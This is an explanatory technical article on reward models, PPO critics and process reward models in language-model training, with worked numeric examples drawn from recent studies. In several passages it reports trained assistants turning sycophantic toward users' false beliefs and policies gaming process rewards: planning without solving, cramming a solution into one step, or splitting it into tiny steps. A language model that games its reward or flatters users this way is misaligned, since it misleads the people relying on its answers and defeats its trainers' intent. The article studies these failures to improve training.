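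The tests of length, confidence, agreement and position are strong evidence because the researchers changed one feature and knew which answer was correct. The evidence on style is weaker because it comes from correlations in existing answers, and the average correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how answers rank. The other tests all use questions with checkable answers, so they are less informative about advice or creative writing, where people rely on reward models most.

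Fein and colleagues also propose a correction that requires no retraining. To correct for length, they average the reward model's final activations over wordy answers and over concise ones, and take the difference as a direction p. They then remove that direction from the activations h of any new answer:

h_corrected = h − α(p · h)p,

where α sets the strength and α = 1 removes the direction completely. The score is typically a weighted sum of the activations, w · h, so the correction changes it by −α(p · h)(w · p). If the score doesn't use the direction, w · p is zero and nothing changes.

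In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), the correction narrowed the gap between concise and wordy answers. On new mathematics problems, choosing the best of 64 answers with the corrected scores raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The paper describes this as no significant loss, but its statistical test ruled out only losses of five percentage points or more, and five points is about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard. On open-ended instructions, the correction improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

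The strength of the correction also needs tuning for each model. When Fein and colleagues completely removed the directions for stated confidence, the correlation between the confidence that a reward model scored highest and whether its choice was correct rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The method failed for agreement with the user, because they could not make a reward model agree less with wrong suggestions without making it agree less with right ones or causing other damage. They expect a simple correction to fail for style too, because style is mixed up with content.

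### What activations reveal about the score

Other studies support reading reward models as measures of answer quality. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of many reward models to detect six properties of an answer: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Probes on a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.6% accuracy on the easier version of the task. They also trained ten reward models and used each to train an assistant. For every property, the probe's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often judges standing in for people preferred the resulting assistant to the model it was trained from.

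This shows that the reward model contains the information, but the score may not depend on it. The score and the probe are separate weighted sums of the same activations. Suppose an answer's activations are two numbers, the first tracking harmlessness and the second tracking length. If the score's weights are (0, 1), the score depends only on length, yet a probe with weights (1, 0) detects harmlessness perfectly. The six properties include verbosity, and a successful verbosity probe likewise wouldn't show that the score rewards long answers.

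Some of the accuracies may also overstate what the probes found. Five reward models had the same accuracy for complexity, 90.9%, as would happen if their probes always gave the more common label. Other differences between the reward models could also explain the correlation with the trained assistants. The ten models differed in their base model and in the number of comparisons they learned from, which ranged from 50,000 to 400,000. More data could improve both the activations and the score without the score depending on the properties that the probes detect.

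Wang and colleagues have better evidence that the activations are useful. During training, they discarded answers whose activations were far from typical examples of all six properties, because they expected the score to be less reliable there. The resulting assistant beat its starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, against about 57% with ordinary training and 54% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. The activations apparently helped to identify scores worth ignoring, but this doesn't show what the scores measure.

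A more direct method is to analyze the score itself. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label 19 features in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. It then estimated each feature's *imprint*, which is how many points the feature adds to the score when the prompt and the other features stay the same. It compared two versions of a reward model, one trained on this dataset and one not. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 without that training and +2.09 with it, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training moved the score toward what the developers wanted, though eloquence still added points.

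An imprint can still mislead if the list omits a feature that accompanies harmlessness, such as a stock phrase of refusal. In 26% of pairs, the trained version also gave the higher score to the answer that people had rejected. Some of these may be rater errors, because the labelling model agreed with the human choice in only 34% of the pairs where both versions preferred the rejected answer. But the scores disagreed with human choices more often when the researchers rewrote answers in a more positive tone, and errors in the original labels would not explain that increase.

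### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

Benchmarks usually grade a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks as people do. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which also matters for training.

Reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. In the simplest case every answer y has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. One training step changes the logit by

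η · π(y) · (r(y) − r̄),

where η is the step size, π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its score and r̄ is the policy's average score. If all the answers that the policy is likely to produce have nearly the same score, every change is close to zero and the policy hardly learns. Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the *reward variance*, the average of (r(y) − r̄)² over the policy's own answers.

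In an invented example, a policy gives answers A, B and C with equal probability and almost never gives D, which is gibberish. One reward model ranks all four correctly but separates the likely answers by only 0.01. Another ranks B and C in the wrong order but spreads its scores widely.

| Answer | True quality | Score from the accurate model | Score from the less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
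| A | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| C | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| D | −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The policy's average quality starts at 0.5. With a step size of 1 and no drift penalty, one step raises it to 0.501 under the accurate model and to 0.530 under the less accurate one. Rescaling the scores wouldn't help, because both models' scores already span −1 to 1. Nearly all of the accurate model's range goes to an answer that the policy never gives.

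The order reverses when the same scores are used to choose between two sampled answers. Only the ranking matters then, so the answers chosen with the accurate model have an average quality of 0.72, compared with 0.61 for the other model. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N. A more accurate model is therefore better for selection but not always better for training.

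They also prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. This proof covers ordinary language models, but their proof that training can be much faster with an inaccurate reward model covers only the simple case where each answer has its own logit.

The experiments used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A strong reward model stood in for human judgement, so the "true" reward was known exactly. Compressing its scores without changing their order produced a reward model with 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Training on this model improved the policy's true reward much more slowly than training on one with 66% accuracy on the policy's own answers and a variance of 0.63. For the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward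 model even worked better than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

Accuracy still matters. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance alone and at 0.94 with variance and accuracy combined. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could decline. The perfectly accurate model was artificial, so the experiment shows that an accurate reward model can teach poorly, but not how often this happens. Lamparth and colleagues cite a real example, a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest score on the original RewardBench trained the weakest policy.

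Reward variance depends on the language model being trained as well as the reward model, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every language model. Razin and colleagues tested publicly available reward models and found that the best one to train with differed from one language model to another.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to reward models that grade an answer on several criteria. The usual weighted average of the criteria had a variance of 0.10 over a policy's answers, compared with 0.17 for accuracy alone and 0.20 for instruction following alone. Averaging can hide real differences, because an accurate but incomplete answer may get the same score as a complete but inaccurate one. But averaging also reduces random grading errors, which raise the variance, so a higher variance is useful only if it reflects real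 differences between answers.

### Where the quality reading has failed

A reward model can fail when the assistant it trains gives answers unlike those in the reward model's test. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained only on other models' answers ranked 76% of pairs of such answers correctly, but only 59% of pairs of the assistant's own. Reward models with this pattern trained assistants poorly and tended to cause overoptimization, which the researchers call *reward hacking*.

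Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small assistant with one of the strong reward models from the study by Fein and colleagues and subtracted points for length. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, which has factual questions without answer options, fell from 56% to 41%. The assistant's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence became less reliable at separating right answers from wrong ones, with the AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Without the penalty, TriviaQA accuracy, average confidence and AUROC stayed where they had been before training.

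Lamparth and colleagues explain that optimization had shifted from length to confidence, because shorter answers have less room for hedging and reward models favour a confident tone. The penalty clearly caused the damage, but the small rise in confidence doesn't by itself explain such a large fall in accuracy. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the correction worked. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none had measured enough side effects in the trained assistant to rule this out.

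Reward models can also fail when users hold false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an unjustified objection, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. The researchers then used best-of-N to select answers from a different language model. As N grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the rest. The effect also depends on the assistant, because one that almost never agrees with a particular false belief produces few agreeing answers to select from.

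An assistant that had gone through full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from. The evidence for deployed systems is less direct. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which OpenAI attributed regressions in a model's behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals during training. This fits their account, but a company's explanation after the fact isn't enough to separate the effect of the reward from the effects of everything else that changed in the same update.

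## Value networks that do not estimate value

A reward model scores an answer once it is complete. PPO, the algorithm that Singhal and colleagues used to train assistants on such scores, trains a second network, the *critic* or *value network*, alongside the policy. The critic outputs a number for every state, and people usually read this number as an estimate of the state's value, the expected future reward under the policy. Researchers who measured the true value found that critics' outputs were often far from it, even in training runs that succeeded. Training can succeed anyway partly because the critic's most basic use doesn't require a correct value.

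### Why a wrong baseline can leave the gradient right

PPO is a *policy-gradient* method. It samples actions, observes the returns and moves the policy's parameters in the direction that should raise the expected return. Each sampled action contributes

∇log π(a | s) · (G − b(s)).

The first factor is the direction that makes the action more likely, and G is the return that followed. The *baseline* b(s) can be any number that depends on the state but not on the action. An action becomes more likely if its return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. PPO uses the critic's output as the baseline.

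Subtracting a baseline removes the average of ∇log π(a | s) · b(s) from the expected update. Because π∇log π equals ∇π, that average over all actions is

Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) b(s) = b(s) · ∇Σ π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0.

The action probabilities always add up to one, so adding the same bonus or penalty to every action has no net effect. The proof does not require b(s) to be a value.

Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between action A (reward 1) and action B (reward 0). Its single parameter θ, currently 0, sets the probability of A to σ(θ), so ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

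| Baseline | Gradient from sampling A | Gradient from sampling B | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.0156 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 22.6 |

The state's true value is 0.5, and in this simple case using it as the baseline removes all the noise. A baseline of 0.25 is 50% too low but still removes three quarters of the variance. With a baseline of 10, half the samples push the policy away from the better action, and it takes 361 times as many samples to get an average as precise as with no baseline. An inaccurate critic makes each update noisier, but the average update still moves the policy toward the better action.

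### Critics for simulated robots

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested the critics of simulated robots learning to walk or hop. On states outside the training data, the critics' predictions were close to the targets in their loss function but about 50% off the true value. The targets included the critic's earlier estimates, so a low loss did not require accurate value estimates. On the training states, the errors were small by both measures, which suggests that the critics had learned those states but did not generalize well to new ones.

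The researchers also measured how much a critic reduced the noise in the gradient. They compared it with a baseline of zero and with a close approximation of the true value, fitted to five million samples. With about 2,000 samples per update, as in standard implementations, the critic seemed to reduce the noise only slightly compared with zero, while the close approximation reduced it much more. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward than agents trained with a critic.

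The proof about baselines explains only part of this result. The robots' training also used the critic's estimates in place of some later rewards, a technique called bootstrapping that the proof does not cover.

Making the critic more accurate still helped. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) periodically made randomly altered copies of the critic and kept whichever had the lowest prediction error. This gave better gradient estimates and higher returns on similar robot tasks.

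### Critics that miss the decisive step

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, the state is the problem plus the text so far. The reward usually comes only at the end, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of a half-written solution is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. Researchers can estimate this probability by restarting the model from the same point many times and counting the successes, which is called Monte Carlo estimation.

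Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, tested whether the critic for a model with 7 billion parameters could pick the best of five next steps sampled from the same partial solution. They used 256 continuations from each step to estimate which was best. For most of training, the critic gave that step its highest output at close to the chance rate of one in five.

The critic nonetheless looked well trained by a standard measure. Its *explained variance*, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score this high just by telling easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the model solves half its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.95 throughout every solution to an easy problem and 0.05 throughout every solution to a hard one has an explained variance of 0.81, but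 its outputs contain no information about which step helped.

VinePPO replaces the critic with the average result of nine new continuations from each step. It was more accurate than PPO on both mathematics datasets in the study. Each update took longer, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in less total time, with 2.8 times fewer updates for the 7-billion-parameter model and 9 times fewer for a smaller one. Only part of this gain comes from a better baseline, because VinePPO also computes the advantage differently. It uses the change in value from one step to the next, while PPO in this study subtracted the critic's output from the final result, which is noisier even with a perfect critic.

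Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, named the problem *value flattening*. The measured probability of success can rise or fall sharply within one answer while the critic's output hardly changes. They found the same pattern in a simple maze game, where the critic's outputs became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

One cause they identify is that the critic has the same target, the final reward R, at every token of an answer. If v_t is the critic's output at token t and v̄ is its average over the T tokens, the loss splits into two parts:

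(1/T) Σ(v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(v_t − v̄)².

The last term is the variance of the outputs within the answer, so any variation adds to the loss. For a correct answer, outputs of 0.5 and 0.9 have a loss of 0.13, while two outputs of 0.7 have a loss of 0.09. This penalty can't be the whole explanation, because over unlimited data the same loss is lowest when each output equals the true value. A state that usually leads to failure would then appear with many targets of 0. The penalty matters because training is finite. Li and colleagues also point out that neighbouring states differ by only one token, so their updates are very similar and tend to pull their values together.

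The proposed remedy is to train the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, with a fourth near the end of long answers. For a model with 4 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests from 37.6% to 45.6%. Training at three randomly chosen points gave 36.6%, so the improvement depended on the spacing of the points as well as their number.

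In these experiments the critic served only as a baseline, so its errors did not bias the expected gradient. Li and colleagues explain why those errors could still do harm. In a finite batch, their effects on the gradient don't cancel exactly. PPO also reuses each batch for several updates and limits how far those updates can change an action's probability. Whether that limit applies depends partly on the sign of the advantage, which an error in the critic can reverse. The proof that a baseline adds no bias does not cover updates limited in this way.

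### Slightly better than a coin toss

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary PPO critic did not reliably show whether a step helped or hurt, which a critic could do even if its scale were wrong. They compared the critic's output with the measured probability of success at successive points in an answer and counted how often the two moved in the same direction. Agreement fell during training from 50.34% to 45.91%, slightly worse than a coin toss. When the model wrongly claimed in one answer to have found the only solution to an equation, the probability of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's output rose by 0.036.

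Whether the critic's output rises or falls after a token affects how PPO divides credit within an answer. When the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's output, neighbouring tokens have the same reward, so their advantages differ only if the critic's outputs do. If the output rises after a harmful token, that token gets a higher advantage than the next one. Training can still teach the model to avoid the harmful token, because it will appear more often in failed answers, but this takes many samples.

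TPPO builds the critic around changes in value. By Bayes' rule, each new token changes the log-odds of success by

log[P(token | success) / P(token | failure)],

where both probabilities are for the current partial answer. If the chance of success is 50% and the next token is three times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds rise from 1 to 3 and the chance of success to 75%. TPPO's critic outputs a change in log-odds at each token, adds up the changes and converts the total into a probability. It learns from the same final rewards as an ordinary critic, so nothing guarantees that its individual changes are correct.

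With the policy held fixed, this critic agreed with the measured direction 52.71% of the time, compared with 50.70% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. In full training, TPPO's average mathematics accuracy was 7.0 percentage points higher than PPO's for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points higher for an 8-billion-parameter model. The gap between the critics' agreement rates was also larger in full training, at 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints, partly because the ordinary critic got worse.

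Better agreement on direction probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Wang and colleagues also gave an ordinary critic TPPO's loss and limited its output to between 0 and 1. This improved PPO somewhat, although in the test with a fixed policy it had barely raised agreement on direction, from 50.51% to 50.70%. The limit may have helped by preventing outputs such as 1.1, which give even a correct answer a negative advantage.

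### When the critic's estimate replaces the outcome

The critic's errors become more serious when training uses its estimates as evidence of how well an action turned out. Waiting for the final reward is noisy, because the reward also depends on everything the model writes afterwards. *Bootstrapping* reduces this noise by using the critic's estimate of the next state instead. The standard method, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), begins with the one-step error

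δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where V is the critic's output, and combines it with later ones:

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later errors get. If λ and the discount γ are both 1 and the only reward comes at the end, the intermediate values cancel and leave R − V(s_t), so the critic is only a baseline. If λ is 0 instead, the advantage of any token before the last is V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), which depends entirely on the critic. Because the next state depends on the action, the proof that a baseline does not bias the policy gradient no longer applies.

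In the earlier example, suppose one more token follows A or B before the reward arrives. The critic should output 1 after A and 0 after B, but it outputs 0.4 after A and 0.6 after B.

| λ | Mean gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.235 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0 | −0.05 |

At λ = 0, training makes the better action less likely, and more samples only make the wrong update more certain. At λ = 0.95, the error hardly matters because the reward is only one step away. In a long answer, for a token written 100 tokens before the end, the actual reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and the rest of the advantage comes from the critic.

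*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure of this kind in models that reason at length before answering. Soon after PPO training began, the answers became much shorter and accuracy fell. The paper traces this partly to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. Both networks read text and output one number, but a reward model learns to score complete answers, while a critic should estimate the expected result of an incomplete one. The copied critic gave low outputs early in an answer and higher ones later, only because the text was becoming more complete. As a result, the advantages of early tokens were too high.

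An invented example shows how this can favour short answers. Suppose the expected reward is 0.8 whether the model ends its answer now or continues. The critic's output is 0.2 now and would rise by 0.01 per token, reaching 0.8 after 60 more tokens. With λ = 0.95, ending now has an average advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while continuing has an average advantage of 0.19 because GAE gives less weight to later increases. The two advantages would be equal with λ = 1 (both 0.6) or with an accurate critic (both 0), so training would not favour the shorter answer in either case.

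Yuan and colleagues corrected the critic's starting point by training it on the actual results of the policy's answers while keeping the policy unchanged. After this *value pretraining*, the answers no longer collapsed. They also set λ to 1 when training the critic, so that the final reward reached early tokens at full strength, but used a lower λ for the policy. On AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 5.6% with ordinary PPO, 29.4% with value pretraining but without separate settings for λ, and 41.9% with both changes. They report the same 29.4% score for λ = 1 throughout, so the first improvement may not come from pretraining alone.

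Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy can use any value function without additional bias. Their derivation supports this only for the baseline, V(s_t). The calculation also uses the critic's estimates of later states, and errors in those estimates can still bias the gradient.

Bootstrapping can be worthwhile despite this risk. With the pretrained critic, AIME accuracy was 41.9% at λ = 0.99 but 29.4% at λ = 1, so the reduction in noise outweighed the bias that bootstrapping introduced. Kazemnejad and colleagues, who did not pretrain their critic in this way, got the best results from PPO at λ = 1. The answers in their experiments were also much shorter, so the quality of the critic may not be the only reason for the difference.

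### Making a reward model into a value function

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that ordinary reward models judge incomplete answers poorly. Nikulkov trained seven reward models of different sizes on pairs of answers. The models ranked 84% to 94% of pairs correctly when they saw complete answers, but only 48% to 60% when they saw just the first half of each answer, where guessing would give 50%.

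The information needed to do better was already in the text. Nikulkov kept the usual loss for complete answers and added two terms. If r_k is the model's output after token k and r_K is its output at the end, the added terms penalize

(r_k − r_K)² and (r_k − r_{k+1})².

Training treats r_K in the first term and r_{k+1} in the second as fixed targets, so only the earlier output moves toward the later one. The first term makes each output predict the final score, much as a critic learns from a final reward. The second makes it predict the next output, as in bootstrapping. Under ideal conditions, the solution to both is the expected final score given the text so far.

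The changes raised the largest model's accuracy on half-finished answers to 88.9% without reducing its accuracy on complete ones. A model with 1.7 billion parameters improved only from 52.3% to 57.6%. This test compares two different answers, so it can't show whether the score tracks good and bad steps within one answer. One example gives some evidence that it does. In a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the new model's score fell sharply at the mistake and partly recovered as the list continued correctly.

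The value interpretation is then nearly correct. Nikulkov still found errors, especially early in an answer. The expectation is over continuations like those in the training data, which may differ from what the policy would write. It is also an expectation of the reward model's own final score, so it includes any bias in that score toward length or confidence.

Even so, the network worked as a critic in PPO with no further training. Using one network as both reward model and critic reduced peak memory use by 27% and time per training step by 19%, while the policy reached similar scores. Copying a reward model into the critic's role can therefore work, depending on whether the reward model's training has given its scores for unfinished answers the right meaning.

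### Training without a critic

Many developers avoid the problem by using methods without a critic, such as RLOO and GRPO. These methods sample several answers to each prompt and use their average reward as the baseline. RLOO leaves the answer being evaluated out of the average, so if two of four answers are correct, a correct answer has a baseline of 1/3, the average reward of the other three, and an advantage of 2/3.

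GRPO includes the answer in its own average, so the baseline becomes 1/2 and the advantage 1/2. As Kazemnejad and colleagues note, this breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. The effect is mild, because it shrinks every advantage in a group of four by a quarter. GRPO then divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how much weight each prompt gets.

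The group average does estimate a value, the expected reward at the start of the answer, but it doesn't estimate the value of later states, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage. A critic whose estimates stay flat across the answer gives almost the same result but takes more compute. This may be why GRPO and PPO had similar results in the experiments by Li, Wang and their respective colleagues. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, GRPO did far better than PPO, whose critic had started as a copy of a reward model.

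| Change to the critic | Model size (parameters) | PPO with ordinary critic | GRPO | PPO with changed critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training at a few spaced points | 4 billion | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Training at a few spaced points | 8 billion | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| Adding up changes in log-odds | 4 billion | 34.6% | 35.4% | 41.6% |
| Adding up changes in log-odds | 8 billion | 37.5% | 38.5% | 45.9% |
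| Value pretraining and separate λ | 32 billion | 5.6% | 35.8% | 41.9% |

The last row gives accuracy on AIME alone, and the others give averages over seven mathematics tests. The studies used different training data, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In the first four rows, an ordinary critic did about as well as a simple average of rewards, and in the last it did far worse. The modified critics beat the simple average every time, although each result comes from the researchers who designed the modification. A critic can be worth training for reasoning tasks, but using a separate network for an ordinary critic brought little benefit.

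## Process reward models read as checks of each step

Like a critic, a process reward model scores partial solutions, but developers usually take a high score to mean that the latest step is correct. This reading is wrong for many of these models because their training labels estimate the chance of success, which is what a critic is supposed to estimate. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) define the term by the correctness of each step, but note that other researchers use it for models that behave like value functions.

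### How continuations become step labels

Human step labels are expensive. PRM800K, the most widely used set, took about 800,000 judgements to cover 12,000 problems, according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). Many developers therefore label steps automatically by Monte Carlo estimation, restarting a language model after each step and counting how many continuations reach the known right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the two usual labels. If K of N continuations succeed, the soft label is K/N, and the hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise.

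Soft labels estimate value, so a process reward model that fits them perfectly is the value function of the model that wrote the continuations.

Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and one step of a solution is "these form ten pairs that each add up to 20." This is wrong, because 1 and 20 make 21. But the completing model may correct the error and still reach 210. If it does so in six of eight continuations, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1, so a wrong step counts as correct.

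The opposite happens when a solution to a hard geometry problem begins with a good choice of coordinates, but the completing model gets the algebra wrong in all eight attempts. Both labels are then 0. A stronger model might have solved the problem in five of the eight, so the labels depend on which model completes the solution, even though the correctness of the step doesn't.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared continuation labels with human labels and found both errors. The human labels came from ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step. Continuation labels placed the first error too early mainly on problems that the completing model rarely solved, where it would often go wrong after a correct step. When the completing model was strong at mathematics, the labels placed the first error too late mainly on problems that it usually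 solved, where it could recover from a wrong step.

Eight continuations also give a noisy estimate. If the true chance of success is 50%, the soft label has a standard deviation of about 0.18. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) proposes training on the count of successes instead of treating the fraction as exact. More continuations would reduce the noise, but the soft label would then converge to the completing model's chance of success, which may still be high after a wrong step. Hard labels can get worse with more continuations: a wrong step that the model repairs 5% of the time is labeled "correct" 34% of the time with eight continuations and 96% of the time with 64.

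### Good at choosing answers, poor at finding errors

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared step labels from continuations, a large language model acting as judge, and people. They trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on each type of label. They tested the models on best-of-8 selection across seven mathematics benchmarks and on ProcessBench, where a model must locate the first error in a solution or report that there is none. ProcessBench's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one.

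| Source of labels | Training examples | Accuracy of the chosen answer | F1 for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The order reverses completely. It also reverses between continuations and the judge, which is the fairest comparison because both were used to label the same solutions, while the human labels covered different solutions and far fewer of them.

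The lead in selection is small, however. About two thirds of the one-point gap between continuation labels and human labels came from one benchmark, Minerva Math. Majority voting, which picks the most common of the eight answers, scored 66.2% and beat all three models. It is safer to conclude that continuation labels were about as good as human labels for selection and much worse for finding errors.

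Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DuaShepherd*, found much the same with Math-Shepherd, a public set of continuation labels. A model trained on it scored 25.3 on ProcessBench, against 57.5 for one trained on human labels. When each model chose among 64 answers, the two tied at 47.2% with one answer generator, the Math-Shepherd model led 82.0% to 80.8% with another, and it trailed 54.4% to 59.4% with a third.

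Selection counts only the final answer, so a reward model can do well at it without checking each step correctly. Zhang and colleagues had people check correct answers and found that many rested on flawed reasoning, especially on harder problems. A model that strictly checks steps gives these answers low scores and does worse at selection as a result, whereas a model that predicts success should rate them highly. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, a model trained on Math-Shepherd located the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels.

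The results by difficulty also fit the success reading. On grade-school problems, the model trained on the 860,000 continuation examples was better at finding errors than the one trained on human labels, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, the continuation-trained model reported an error in 46% of the correct solutions, compared with 14% for the model trained on human labels. This is the expected result if the continuation labels often marked correct steps as wrong because the model completing the solutions couldn't finish a hard problem.

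Developers can make the labels reflect correctness more closely. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which continuations and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the 860,000 examples, yet error-finding rose to about the judge's level. A 7-billion-parameter model they trained on a larger filtered set reached 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8 selection, ahead of majority voting. Ding and colleagues instead divided the completing model's success rate after a given step by its success rate from scratch, capping the result at 1. If a model solves a problem half the time both from scratch and after that step, the label is 1, not 0.5. Together with a more careful choice of training examples, this raised F1 from 19.9 to 59.1.

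### How to combine the step scores

A process reward model scores each step of an answer, so best-of-N needs a rule for combining those scores before it can rank the answers. The right rule depends on what the scores measure.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the chance that the whole solution is correct, and B is better. If each score is the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, the last score already reflects the whole solution, so A is better. A's low early scores then only mean that success looked unlikely at that point.

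Zhang and colleagues found this pattern. For models trained on continuations, selecting answers by the last score worked better than using the product or the minimum, while the opposite held for models trained on labels from people or the judge. Their main comparison used the product for every model, so it probably understated how well the continuation model could select answers. Gadetsky and colleagues found an exception. They trained a model to judge step correctness, and the last score did marginally better than the product.

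Reading the scores as predictions of success also helps explain a pattern that Zhang and colleagues considered a defect. In four public process reward models, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of answers. They concluded that developers had tuned the models for best-of-N until the scores reflected outcomes instead of steps. But a predictor of success should give its lowest score to the final step whenever the final answer is wrong, because no later step can correct it.

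### Adding up step scores in training

Process reward models have been harder to use in training than in selection. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained its process reward model on human step labels, so continuation labels did not cause the problems in its experiments. The model scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, a little above the best earlier result the paper cites.

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. Suppose an answer has two general planning steps, which the process reward model scores at +0.8 each, followed by two wrong solution steps, which it scores at −0.4 and −0.3.

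| Step | Score | Credit by summing | Credit by the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | +0.8 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| Plan | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Solve (wrong) | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Solve (wrong) | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Each score in the table is reasonable, but their sums make planning more likely and solving less likely. The policy in the experiment learned to think about problems without solving them. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

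Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so that the worst step sets the credit for itself and everything before it, and later steps get none. With the same process reward model, accuracy reached 49.3% at the best checkpoint, compared with 48.3% from training on checked final answers. The policy still began exploiting the scores at about training step 270, when the process reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Supplying the right answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

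Another failure came from the baseline. In one version, the researchers subtracted an average step reward at every step, so the total subtracted grew with the number of steps the policy wrote. If two answers both earn 0.6 in total and the baseline is 0.1 per step, a two-step answer keeps 0.4 and a six-step answer keeps nothing. The policy learned to write everything as one very long step.

Rahman and colleagues caused the reverse problem by basing 40% of the reward on the fraction of steps judged correct. The fraction is 0.75 for an answer with three correct steps and one wrong one, but splitting each correct step into three raises it to 0.9. The policy therefore broke simple operations into many tiny steps. Dividing each step's reward by the number of steps led the policy to put whole solutions into one step instead.

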